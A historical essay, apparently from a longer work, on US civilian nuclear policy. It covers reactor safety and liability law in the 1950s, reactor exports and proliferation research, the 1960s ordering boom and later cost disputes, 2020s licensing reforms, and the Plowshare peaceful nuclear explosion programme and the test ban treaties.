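Some critics had other motives. Three trade unions challenged the permit after Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman and a personal enemy of Strauss, encouraged them to. A union official wrote in a memo that the case supported their argument that only the government could cope with the technical problems. But the AEC had given its opponents good reason to complain. It refused to give the governor of Michigan the advisers' letter and asked the Joint Committee to keep it confidential, although an AEC official had already given a copy to Cisler's company.

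An appeals court ruled for the unions in 1960. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in June 1961, holding that the AEC could wait to make its final judgement on safety until the companies applied to run the reactor. In his dissent, Justice William O. Douglas called this a "light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

On 5 October 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose inside the reactor and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and nobody was hurt. Engineers had added the zirconium late in the project as a precaution against melted fuel, so the accident was the kind of surprise Brooks had predicted. It was also the kind of accident Vance had thought the companies could manage. The reactor ran again briefly from 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

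### Who would pay for an accident

Companies that wanted to build reactors also worried about lawsuits. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that the damage from one accident might exceed everything a company or its insurer owned. American insurers formed pools and offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, though they had never offered any other industry more than $15 million. The electricity companies wanted more. In 1955 Consolidated Edison of New York said the insurance problem would not slow its reactor, but a year later its president said the company would not put fuel in the reactor until somebody solved it.

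The AEC's staff proposed that the government pay, without limit, for all damage above the private insurance, because nobody could estimate the worst case. Anderson, who had run an insurance business, wanted a ceiling that would not alarm colleagues who worried about the budget. His staff director suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. In June 1956 the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a 200,000-kilowatt plant might do as much as $900 million of property damage. Two companies were already planning plants at least that large. Anderson kept the $500 million ceiling, and the AEC accepted it to get a law passed.

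After the Democrats let the bill lapse that summer, Brookhaven National Laboratory made a fuller study for the AEC, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. It considered a large reactor about 30 miles from a city of a million people. In the worst case, half of the radioactive material escaped and the weather carried it towards people. WASH-740 estimated that this would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage to property. In the mildest case, nobody outside the plant was harmed.

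The experts that Brookhaven consulted could only guess at the probability. Their guesses for a major accident ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor each year. If the highest guess is right, and every major accident is as bad as the worst case, 100 reactors would kill an average of

100 × 3,400 ÷ 100,000 = 3.4

people a year. This is far fewer than coal mining killed, and it helps to explain why well-informed people were willing to go ahead. But the guesses differ by a factor of 10,000, and no one had enough experience of large reactors to know whether even the highest was high enough.

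Eisenhower signed the Price–Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. It required each operator to buy as much private insurance as it could, about $60 million. The government would add up to $500 million, and liability for an accident was capped at the total of $560 million. In Brookhaven's worst case, that would have covered about 8% of the property damage and left nothing for deaths and injuries, unless Congress later voted more money.

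The liability cap was a civilian exemption in the law, and the promise of atomic power was essential to it. Legislators would hardly have limited accident victims' rights for an industry they expected little from. The companies' interest in profit also mattered, since they had asked for protection and could credibly refuse to run reactors without it. In 1953 the National Security Council had expected reactor owners to carry these risks themselves.

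Congress had alternatives. In January 1956 a panel that advised the Joint Committee had said the industry could wait two or three years for a solution. Holifield wanted the government to build the first large reactors itself, on isolated sites. He opposed the 1956 version of the bill because he thought it would encourage companies to take "blind risks with human lives", and he had also attacked the Fermi permit. Although Holifield was one of the loudest advocates of the race and Strauss said there was no race, Holifield was the more cautious of the two about safety.

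The Act also changed how the AEC licensed reactors, largely because of the Fermi dispute. It made the committee of safety advisers permanent, and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on power reactors and hold a public hearing on each application. Under those rules, people living near Lagoona Beach could have read the letter of 6 June 1956 before the AEC issued the permit.

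## Reactor exports, the ordering boom and their costs, 1955–2026

The United States began offering reactors to other countries in 1955, two years before its own first full-size atomic power station opened. By 1961 it had signed 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on research, with 37 countries and West Berlin. The agreements covered reactors, uranium fuel and radioactive isotopes for hospitals and farms, and the AEC trained foreign scientists in its laboratories. Holl and colleagues quote an official who hoped this would amount to an "Atomic Marshall Plan", named after the American aid that had helped Western Europe recover from the war.

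The AEC often preferred to deal with one country at a time, because this gave it more influence than working through an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nevertheless opened in Vienna in October 1957. Its job was to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to run safeguards, which are the accounts and inspections meant to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. It adopted its first inspection system in 1961. Until then, the only safeguards on exports were those that each supplier wrote into its contracts.

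Western Europe seemed to need atomic power more than most places, and Eisenhower gave his strongest support to Euratom, the joint atomic agency of six European countries. By 1960, however, Europe was producing more coal and buying cheap oil from the Middle East, so Euratom had to lower its forecasts. The export programme survived, and it also strengthened ties with allies and found customers for American companies, aims that didn't depend on a fuel shortage.

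### The CIRUS reactor

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor as development aid. It was based on a Canadian reactor that ran on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow the neutrons. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few neutrons, so the fuel does not have to be enriched. The United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, short for Canada, India, Reactor, United States.

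This design suited a country that could not enrich uranium, but it was also good at making plutonium. At full power CIRUS could produce roughly nine kilograms a year, enough for one or two bombs. India promised in its 1956 agreement with Canada to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, regarded foreign inspections as an insult to Indian sovereignty. India learned to make the reactor's fuel from its own uranium, so no foreign supplier had a claim to the used fuel.

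CIRUS started up in July 1960. India then had to dissolve the used fuel in acid and chemically separate the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. It finished a plant for this at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1964. The United States had already published much of the chemistry, and an American company helped with the design. Bhabha had a civilian reason for wanting the plant. India had little uranium but a great deal of thorium, and he planned to use plutonium to start a long series of breeder reactors that would eventually run on thorium.

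China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. Indian scientists began studying nuclear explosives soon afterwards. In 1970 the American government told India that using American heavy water to make an explosive would break the two countries' contract, and in 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning about CIRUS, the reactor Canada had supplied. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and described the test as peaceful. Fuhrmann points out in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the plutonium came from CIRUS, a civilian reactor. Canada suspended its nuclear help within days.

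The promise of civilian benefits explains the transfer fairly well, since Canada is unlikely to have given India a plutonium-producing reactor for any other purpose. It does not explain the explosion, which more likely came from India's fear of China and wish for prestige. A Canadian refusal might only have delayed the test. India later built a larger reactor of the same general kind, Dhruva, which started up in 1985.

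Like India, other countries found military uses for civilian nuclear help. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly practised reprocessing with fuel pellets it had irradiated in a research reactor from the United States. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists, and the United States trained South African ones. Fuhrmann argues that suppliers usually give such help to gain cooperation. The United States, for example, wanted to strengthen its alliance with Iran and influence Iranian policy on oil prices.

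### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

Most countries that received civilian nuclear help never tried to build a bomb, so a few cases like these cannot show whether such help usually makes a difference. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even of help that seemed innocuous, such as training scientists.

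The cause might also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to collect civilian agreements. The type of help may matter too. Kroenig's research links the spread of weapons to a narrower category of "sensitive" help, which covers enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. He also co-wrote *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), a response to Fuhrmann in the same journal.

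Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts a country as having an energy programme only if it has a power reactor running or under construction. This definition excludes more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that had signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Of the countries that meet it, 28 never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009.

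He then compares the chance that a country would begin a weapons programme in any given year from 1954 to 2000. It was 0.51% for countries with an energy programme and 0.20% for those without. The difference is large but based on few cases, about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years (one country observed for one year) against eleven in 5,418. If countries are grouped instead by whether they already had a power reactor running, the figures are 0.17% with a reactor and 0.25% without, and the 0.17% represents a single case.

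Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. When Miller controls for this, an energy programme multiplies the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, which is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by more than seven. Among the countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. Counting North Korea, which is hard to classify, as having an energy programme changes this to five of ten and two of seven.

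Miller acknowledges that such small numbers limit what his tests can detect. The results are good evidence against the belief that power stations commonly lead to bombs, but they do not rule out a moderate effect.

Miller also suggests why the effect might be small. A country that announces an energy programme attracts scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency reported that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend on buying a large reactor from abroad, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead secretly acquired the technology to enrich uranium, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work. Power stations also make a country easier to punish. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most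 of the others could lose their fuel supply if they broke non-proliferation rules.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. CIRUS never generated electricity for the public, and Miller leaves research reactors out of his measure because so many countries have them. India had power reactors under construction before 1974, but they did not supply the plutonium. The cheap help countries could get early on, such as research reactors, training and published chemistry, may have been more useful to bomb-makers than the power stations that were supposed to follow.

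In response to the Indian test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for exports. During the 1970s the United States also opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in each case it at least partly blocked the sale or secured tighter safeguards. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing and the commercial use of breeder reactors in the United States. This was restraint in the full sense, because the AEC had treated the breeder as the long-term future of nuclear power, with an "almost limitless" supply of fuel. President Reagan lifted the ban on reprocessing in 1981, but no company took up commercial reprocessing.

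### Turnkey plants

In November 1962 the AEC told President Kennedy that reactors cooled by ordinary water were "on the threshold of economic competitiveness". It thought nuclear plants might generate as much as two-thirds of American electricity by 2000, but called this figure optimistic. Kennedy did not endorse the report, and his advisers saw no urgent need for nuclear power. The government had spent less on demonstration reactors since Eisenhower's second term.

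Manufacturers started the boom instead. On 12 December 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt reactor from General Electric for Oyster Creek, New Jersey. General Electric promised to deliver the whole plant, ready to run, at a fixed price adjustable only for inflation. Jersey Central expected the plant to become cheaper to run than a conventional one within five years, without government subsidy. Electricity companies soon bought eight more of these "turnkey" plants.

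Pope writes in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* that General Electric and its main rival, Westinghouse, knew they would lose money on the turnkey plants and hoped to recover it from later sales. The companies were racing in the ordinary commercial sense, since neither wanted the other to capture the market. The fixed price also made the promise of cheap power much more convincing. Other electricity companies could treat it as evidence of what a reactor cost, even though General Electric expected to lose money at that price.

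Within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement, American electricity companies had ordered 75 reactors with a total capacity of more than 45,000 megawatts. They placed 50 of these orders in 1966 and 1967. Most of the later contracts had no fixed price, so buyers would have to pay any increase in costs.

The reactors were also getting bigger. By 1967 companies were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the largest that had operated for any length of time produced about 255. Engineers expected large plants to produce cheaper electricity, as they had with coal, because doubling the size of a reactor vessel or a control room does not double its cost. But even the first turnkey plant, Oyster Creek, did not start up until 1969, so companies ordering in 1967 could not learn from its operation. Holl and colleagues write that most of the new designs were based on assumptions and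 extrapolations about safety and reliability instead of operating experience.

Larger reactors were harder to keep cool in an accident, because a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and a larger core produces more of it. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system had to flood the core quickly. In 1971, when dozens of large plants were already under construction, the AEC learned from experiments that these systems might not work as designed. It revised its standards at once, and hearings on the new rules lasted a year and a half.

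### How light water became the standard

Almost all the reactors in the boom were light-water reactors. The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argues that this design won mainly because it had a head start. The Navy had paid to develop it for submarines, where compactness matters more than cheap electricity, and the design then moved into power stations with Shippingport.

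The argument depends on learning by doing, which means that each plant built makes the next one cheaper. Suppose the first plant of any design costs $150 million, and after ten plants the cost falls to $100 million for design A and $90 million for design B. If the Navy has already paid for ten plants of design A, a company choosing today can pay $100 million for A or $150 million for B. It will sensibly choose A, and so will the next company. Economists call this lock-in, and it means nobody finds out that B would have become cheaper.

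The AEC's experience in the 1960s fits this account. In 1964 it asked industry to propose more efficient types of reactor. It accepted two of the four proposals it received, and only one was built. In 1967 it worried that other designs faced "a severe test" in competing with light-water reactors. Cheap American fuel and American support for Euratom helped light-water reactors spread in Europe, and even France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

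It is harder to show that a better design lost. The United States tried several others, but of the six plants from the AEC's demonstration programme still running in 1984, five used light water. A sodium-cooled plant in Nebraska had lasted about two years, and a plant in Ohio cooled by an organic liquid less than three. These failures may only reflect a lack of practice, as Cowan's theory would predict, but the designs could also have been worse. Canada stuck with heavy water and built reactors that worked well, while Britain had a long series of expensive delays after sticking with gas cooling.

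Either way, the race to build the first power station narrowed the choice of reactor types early, and the orders of the late 1960s left little chance to test every promising type first, as Strauss had planned.

### The split of the AEC and the cancellations

In 1954 Congress gave the AEC the job of both promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. By the early 1970s critics were complaining that it could not judge safety impartially while promoting nuclear power. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC and moved licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency.

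The industry was already in trouble. Federal regulators granted 23 construction permits in 1974 but only two in 1979. Orders nearly stopped in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s the companies had dropped about fifty reactors from their plans.

Slower growth in the demand for electricity was one of the main causes. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year, enough to double in ten years, but in the 1970s the rate fell to about 4%, which adds only 48% in ten years. Companies that had ordered for the higher rate would have had far too many power stations, and they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Inflation and high interest rates made the remaining projects more expensive. In the Pacific Northwest, a group of public electricity companies started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original cost estimate. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25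 billion of bonds.

On 28 March 1979 a combination of equipment failures and operators' mistakes let the cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The core was badly damaged, but little radioactivity got out, and investigators found very little effect on health. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980. The accident greatly reduced public confidence and led to costly new requirements, but it cannot have caused the collapse in orders, which had come several years earlier.

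Reactors ordered during the boom kept opening all the same. Their share of American electricity rose from 1.4% in 1970 to 11% in 1980, and later to about a fifth. That is well short of the half that President Nixon predicted in 1973 for the year 2000, but still a very large amount of electricity.

### Coal, caution and cost

Much of that electricity would otherwise have come from coal, and smoke from coal kills people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors had produced by published death rates for fossil fuels. Their rate for coal was about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). A 1,000-megawatt reactor that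 runs 80% of the time produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about

7 × 29 ≈ 200

people a year.

The answer depends on what would have replaced the reactors. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues replied in 2013 that comparing nuclear power only with fossil fuels was misleading, because the money could have gone into renewable energy and saving electricity. This is a reasonable point about today's choices, but it is less convincing for the 1970s, when wind and solar power supplied very little electricity and were expensive, though better insulation was available. The death rate for coal also varies greatly with the chimney filters and how many people live nearby. Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for coal to be as safe as nuclear power, with the thousands of cancer deaths that the World Health Organization expects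 from the 1986 Chernobyl accident counted.

Germany provides a more direct test, because it closed working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal had replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

These figures support applying the cost-of-delay argument to the past. If rules and protests stopped useful reactors, caution also led to deaths. Peter Lang, in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), calculated that up to 9.5 million more deaths might have been avoided if reactors had continued to spread and get cheaper as they had before the 1970s. That assumption is very generous, because the early trend includes years when manufacturers sold at a loss, and the later slump in demand would have left many of the extra reactors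 with no coal to replace.

Researchers disagree about why costs rose. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, found that American costs fell in the early years and then rose steeply, while South Korean costs later declined. It concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied that the paper's measure left out interest during construction, a large part of the cost of a slow project, and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures.

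Those who blame excessive caution point out that regulators often changed the rules while a plant was half built. Workers then had to tear out pipes and cables they had just installed, and a company that had borrowed $1 billion at 10% paid another $100 million in interest for every year of delay. Pope says most studies have found the regulatory costs largely justified by safety and security concerns. He puts more weight on the industry's habits. Unlike the French, American companies never settled on a standard design, and they often started building before the engineering was finished.

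A study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), found some support for both views. More than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising workers, and safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings.

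The two explanations overlap. Companies ordered large reactors before anyone had run one, so regulators were bound to find problems after construction had begun. Some of the cost blamed on regulation was therefore a delayed result of the rush to order. France built dozens of similar reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from them, which suggests that a large and fairly quick programme could work if the design was settled first.

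### Faster licences and new exports

In the 2020s supporters of nuclear power revived the old arguments for it, partly to meet AI's demand for electricity. Data centres need power day and night, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was unprofitable. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. They set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400,000 megawatts by 2050 and required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

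The orders contained both the cost-of-delay argument, that the NRC guarded against remote risks without considering the harm its caution caused, and the rival-gain argument, that most reactors built around the world since 2017 used foreign designs. They also listed AI as one reason for needing more power. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. That change restored a little of the regulator's concern for the industry, which Congress had removed in 1974.

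The case for haste is stronger now than it was in 1956, because engineers have run light-water reactors for more than sixty years and know how they behave. Regulators who decide quickly on another copy of a familiar plant are unlikely to miss much. They are more likely to miss something in a new design. In December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule, the NRC's staff finished their safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming. They had far better information than the AEC had about the Fermi reactor, but very few people in the United States have ever operated a commercial plant of this type.

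Forecasts of demand also deserve some suspicion. A reactor ordered in 2026 will probably not produce electricity until the 2030s, and nobody knows how much power data centres will use by then. In 1970, after two decades of steady growth, electricity companies were at least as confident in their forecasts as forecasters are today.

The United States is also trying to sell reactors abroad again, and the State Department runs programmes to help other countries prepare for small reactors. Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States have promised $4.2 billion to expand their production of nuclear fuel, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that they did not say where the money would come from. One of their motives is to take business from Russia, which has become the leading exporter of reactors.

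Miller's explanation of why power stations rarely led to bombs depends partly on who sells the fuel. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, concluded that the United States was losing its ability to use civilian nuclear sales to discourage weapons programmes. A country that buys its reactors and fuel from Russia has less reason to fear an American threat to cut off supplies. Competition among sellers might also weaken safeguards, since a buyer who dislikes one supplier's conditions can go to another.

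## Peaceful nuclear explosions and the test ban treaties, 1957–1996

While the AEC was offering reactors to other countries, physicists at its Livermore weapons laboratory in California were looking for civilian uses for the bomb. A nuclear explosive packs a great deal of energy into a fairly cheap device, so it might dig a canal or a harbour for less than ordinary explosives and machinery. According to *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023), the Suez crisis of 1956 led Harold Brown, one of the physicists, to think about blasting a new sea-level canal. In June 1957 the AEC approved a programme called Plowshare, after the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into plowshares.

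Edward Teller, who soon became Livermore's director, made grand promises. When he was in Alaska in 1959 to promote Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson, an Anchorage newspaper reported his offer to anyone whose mountain was in the wrong place: "just drop us a card." By then the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and they had to decide whether it should cover explosions like those planned for Chariot.

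### Why a peaceful device is hard to tell from a weapon

The AEC knew from the start that the nuclear parts of an explosive for digging canals are much the same as those of a warhead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* says that the two designs were so similar that the AEC could not declassify the civilian one, and that the AEC at first ran the whole programme in secret.

Engineers also wanted many of the same improvements in peaceful and military explosives. A slim explosive is cheaper to lower down a borehole and easier to fit in a missile. One that gets less of its energy from fission leaves less fallout, which is useful near a canal or near one's own troops. Any explosion also shows designers whether their device works, so a country could test a warhead while digging a harbour.

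Foreign observers can use seismographs to estimate the size of an explosion, but not to determine its purpose. They could learn more by inspecting the device beforehand, but they would also learn how to build one.

Plowshare's purpose would have been hard for an outsider to judge. The United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests between 1961 and 1973, with 35 separate explosions. The Department of Energy's list describes 15 of the tests as "device-development" experiments, which mostly tried out new explosives, and only three as attempts to produce something a company could sell. The AEC announced the size of most tests in advance but kept the size of some device-development tests secret. This does not mean that Plowshare was a cover for weapons work, since the AEC could openly test weapons underground in those years and did so far more often, but a Soviet official reading the same list would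 have had no way to rule it out.

### The appeals to Eisenhower

On 24 June 1957 Teller went to the White House with Ernest Lawrence, who had founded the Livermore laboratory, and their colleague Mark Mills. American diplomats in London were then proposing a temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the three physicists told Eisenhower that they could now make a "clean" hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout. They expected to reduce fallout further, but only if testing continued.

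Teller also brought up civilian uses, though the appeal was mostly about weapons. Eisenhower was impressed, and two days later he told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. According to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Eisenhower had suggested sharing the clean bomb with "the other fellow", and outside his office Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this was a bad idea. If clean bombs were mainly a way to spare the world fallout, it would have been good for the Soviet Union to have them too, but Teller was treating them as an advantage over a rival.

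Other experts doubted that a completely clean bomb was possible or useful. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The physicist Hans Bethe pointed out in a note to Eisenhower's science adviser, *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, that neutrons from a bomb exploded at ground level would make the soil radioactive, and that the soil would come down as fallout however clean the bomb was. A bomb buried to dig a canal would have the same problem.

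The civilian promise seems to have been secondary even for some of its supporters. In 1958 Eisenhower's national security assistant, Robert Cutler, urged him to develop clean weapons. The next day Cutler sent him a short note, *Memorandum for Eisenhower From Cutler*, to add "one very important reason" he had forgotten to mention, which was that clean explosions could dig harbours and canals, open mines and free trapped oil.

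Weapons were also the main issue in March 1958, when the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed a two-year halt to testing. His *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* shows that he dropped the idea after Strauss, the deputy defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. A draft of the announcement said that laboratory research would continue, partly because of the "promising applications of nuclear explosions to peaceful uses". Dulles evidently thought that the country could halt testing without giving up the prospect of peaceful uses.

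### An exemption that Eisenhower wanted

By August 1958 Eisenhower was ready to suspend testing, and the new AEC chairman, John McCone, asked him for an exception. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that McCone wanted to allow peaceful explosions if they were fully contained underground. He suggested using them to extract oil from the Athabasca sands in Canada, or to produce useful heat in salt domes, with the United Nations inspecting the work. Eisenhower replied that he "had been searching his mind for some way to allow this exception", but the American diplomat James Wadsworth had warned him that an exception might lose the United States the political credit for stopping tests.

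He raised the idea again a few days later. General Andrew Goodpaster's notes, also titled *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, record that the treatment of peaceful explosions was causing "a great deal of difficulty" within the government. Eisenhower thought it reasonable to let them continue. Christian Herter of the State Department told him that some scientists objected because an exception would make cheating easier for the Soviet Union. When Eisenhower announced the suspension on 22 August, he left the question of peaceful explosions to the negotiators.

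This is good evidence that the promise was itself part of the motive. Eisenhower was speaking in private, to people who didn't need a public excuse, and he plainly wanted the canals and the oil. But he gave up the exemption because he cared more about world opinion and worried about cheating.

The moratorium began in November 1958 and lasted almost three years. It delayed Plowshare much more than the program had delayed the moratorium. In October Teller had sent the AEC a list of projects that included two Alaskan harbours, a canal across the Alaska Peninsula and a channel through a Pacific reef. His engineers now had to use TNT instead of nuclear explosives, and in one series in Nevada they set off 122 charges to learn how to dig ditches.

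Meanwhile, the negotiators in Geneva tried to design an exemption that nobody could abuse. The Americans suggested keeping the explosives for civilian projects in sealed boxes under international guard to prevent anyone from improving them, but Soviet delegates wanted to see inside the boxes. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows that in June 1960 Herter, by then secretary of state, was still asking how to keep research explosions from helping weapons designers.

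The two sides had larger disagreements, though, over how many inspections to allow and how small an underground test they could detect. Teller thought the American scientists were badly wrong about detection. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records Teller saying in December 1958 that the talks would produce an agreement very much to the disadvantage of the United States. The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

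### Sedan and the treaty of 1963

The first Plowshare explosion, Gnome, took place in a salt bed in New Mexico on 10 December 1961. The AEC had invited several hundred people to watch. The explosion was supposed to stay underground, but a radioactive cloud came out of the shaft within minutes, and workers had to wash cars in the area.

Sedan, on 6 July 1962, was a much bigger experiment. Engineers buried a 104-kiloton device, which had the energy of 104,000 tons of TNT, about 190 metres deep in the Nevada desert. If such a device is too shallow, much of its energy escapes into the air, and if it is too deep, the ground heaves up and falls back into the hole. Sedan was close to the best depth. It threw out about 12 million tons of earth, or

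12,000,000 ÷ 104,000 ≈ 115

tons for each ton of TNT, and left a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep.

The test succeeded at digging a crater but was less successful as a demonstration of clean explosives. About 70% of the energy came from fusion, which produces less fallout than fission, but radioactive dust still drifted across several states. That would be a serious objection to a canal, which would need a long row of such craters and have people living nearby.

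The fallout also created a legal problem, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned underground explosions that caused "radioactive debris to be present" outside the borders of the country conducting them. It also banned weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the air, under water or in space. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a ban on tests everywhere except underground, with an exemption for peaceful explosions. Soviet negotiators objected to the exemption. In Moscow the following July, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, gave it up in return for a clause that let countries withdraw from the treaty.

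Taken literally, the clause on debris would have ruled out a canal through Panama and probably most other large excavations. The AEC preferred a looser reading, which Pell says would count debris as a violation only if its radioactivity exceeded internationally accepted standards. The clause itself mentions no minimum amount. Soviet officials also took a relaxed view. In January 1965 they dug a reservoir in Kazakhstan with a 140-kiloton explosion called Chagan, and monitors detected its debris over Japan. The United States complained but did not pursue the matter. Three months later an American test, Palanquin, unexpectedly blew out a crater and sent up a cloud that nearly reached Canada.

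The promise of peaceful explosions weakened how governments applied the treaty, but it does not explain the treaty's biggest gap, which allowed weapons tests to continue underground. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Eisenhower had already considered leaving underground tests out, mainly so that both sides could agree on a monitoring system without a veto. President Kennedy wanted a complete ban, but the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The American military also wanted to keep testing. Of the roughly 1,050 nuclear tests the United States has carried out, only 27, or less than 3%, belonged to Plowshare.

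### Harbours, canals and gas wells

Local people had already opposed Chariot. The AEC described Cape Thompson as far from any human habitation, although an Inupiat community lived about 48 kilometres away at Point Hope and hunted caribou on the land. At a meeting in March 1960, resident Kitty Kinneeveauk told officials that they would not like to see their own homeland blasted by people who did not live there. Biologists in Alaska pressed for proper studies, and the AEC paid for 42, which confirmed that radioactive material passed from lichens to caribou and then to the people who ate the caribou. The AEC never built the harbour.

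The idea of digging a canal with nuclear explosives lasted longer. In 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million to study a sea-level route between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The surveys suggested that blasting the canal might require moving up to 30,000 people. In 1970 the study commission advised that no decision about a canal should assume nuclear excavation would be available.

This left natural gas extraction, which some companies were willing to help pay for. In parts of New Mexico and Colorado, the rock holds a lot of gas but is so dense that the gas hardly flows to a well. An underground nuclear explosion melts and vaporises some of the rock, forming a cavity. The roof then collapses, leaving a tall chimney of rubble with cracks spreading into the surrounding rock. Gas should seep through the cracks into the chimney, where a new well can collect it.

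The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the El Paso Natural Gas Company tried to increase gas recovery with a 29-kiloton nuclear explosion called Gasbuggy on 10 December 1967. They had predicted recovering 67% of the gas, about seven times as much as with ordinary methods. The explosion made a chimney 101 metres high and 46 metres across, and no radioactivity escaped from the ground at the time of the explosion. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which had replaced some of the ordinary hydrogen in the methane. Filtering could not remove it, and El Paso never sold the gas.

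Two more attempts in Colorado did no better commercially. The Rulison explosion of 1969 produced nearly six million cubic metres of gas in a month, but the AEC would not let the company sell that gas either. At Rio Blanco in 1973, engineers set off three explosives one above another to make a single long chimney, but the explosions created three separate cavities instead.

By 1974 the AEC and its partners had put about $82 million into gas wells. The Department of Energy says that even 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40% of this. Companies were also getting better at cracking rock with high-pressure water, which left no tritium in the gas. Plowshare ended in mid-1975.

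Public opposition had also grown. When a gas company wanted to blast a storage cavity under a state forest in Pennsylvania, opponents collected 4,600 signatures, and a local newspaper noted in a headline that the project would employ two to four men. The company gave up within months. By then the 1963 treaty was probably a secondary obstacle. It stood in the way of canals, but the gas wells failed because they lost money and few people wanted the gas.

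### Article V and India's explosion

American enthusiasm for peaceful nuclear explosions had effects abroad that outlasted the programme. When negotiators were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, India and Brazil objected that it would also deny them a valuable civilian technology. American diplomats could not easily dismiss this objection, because the United States had spent years telling the world how valuable the technology was.

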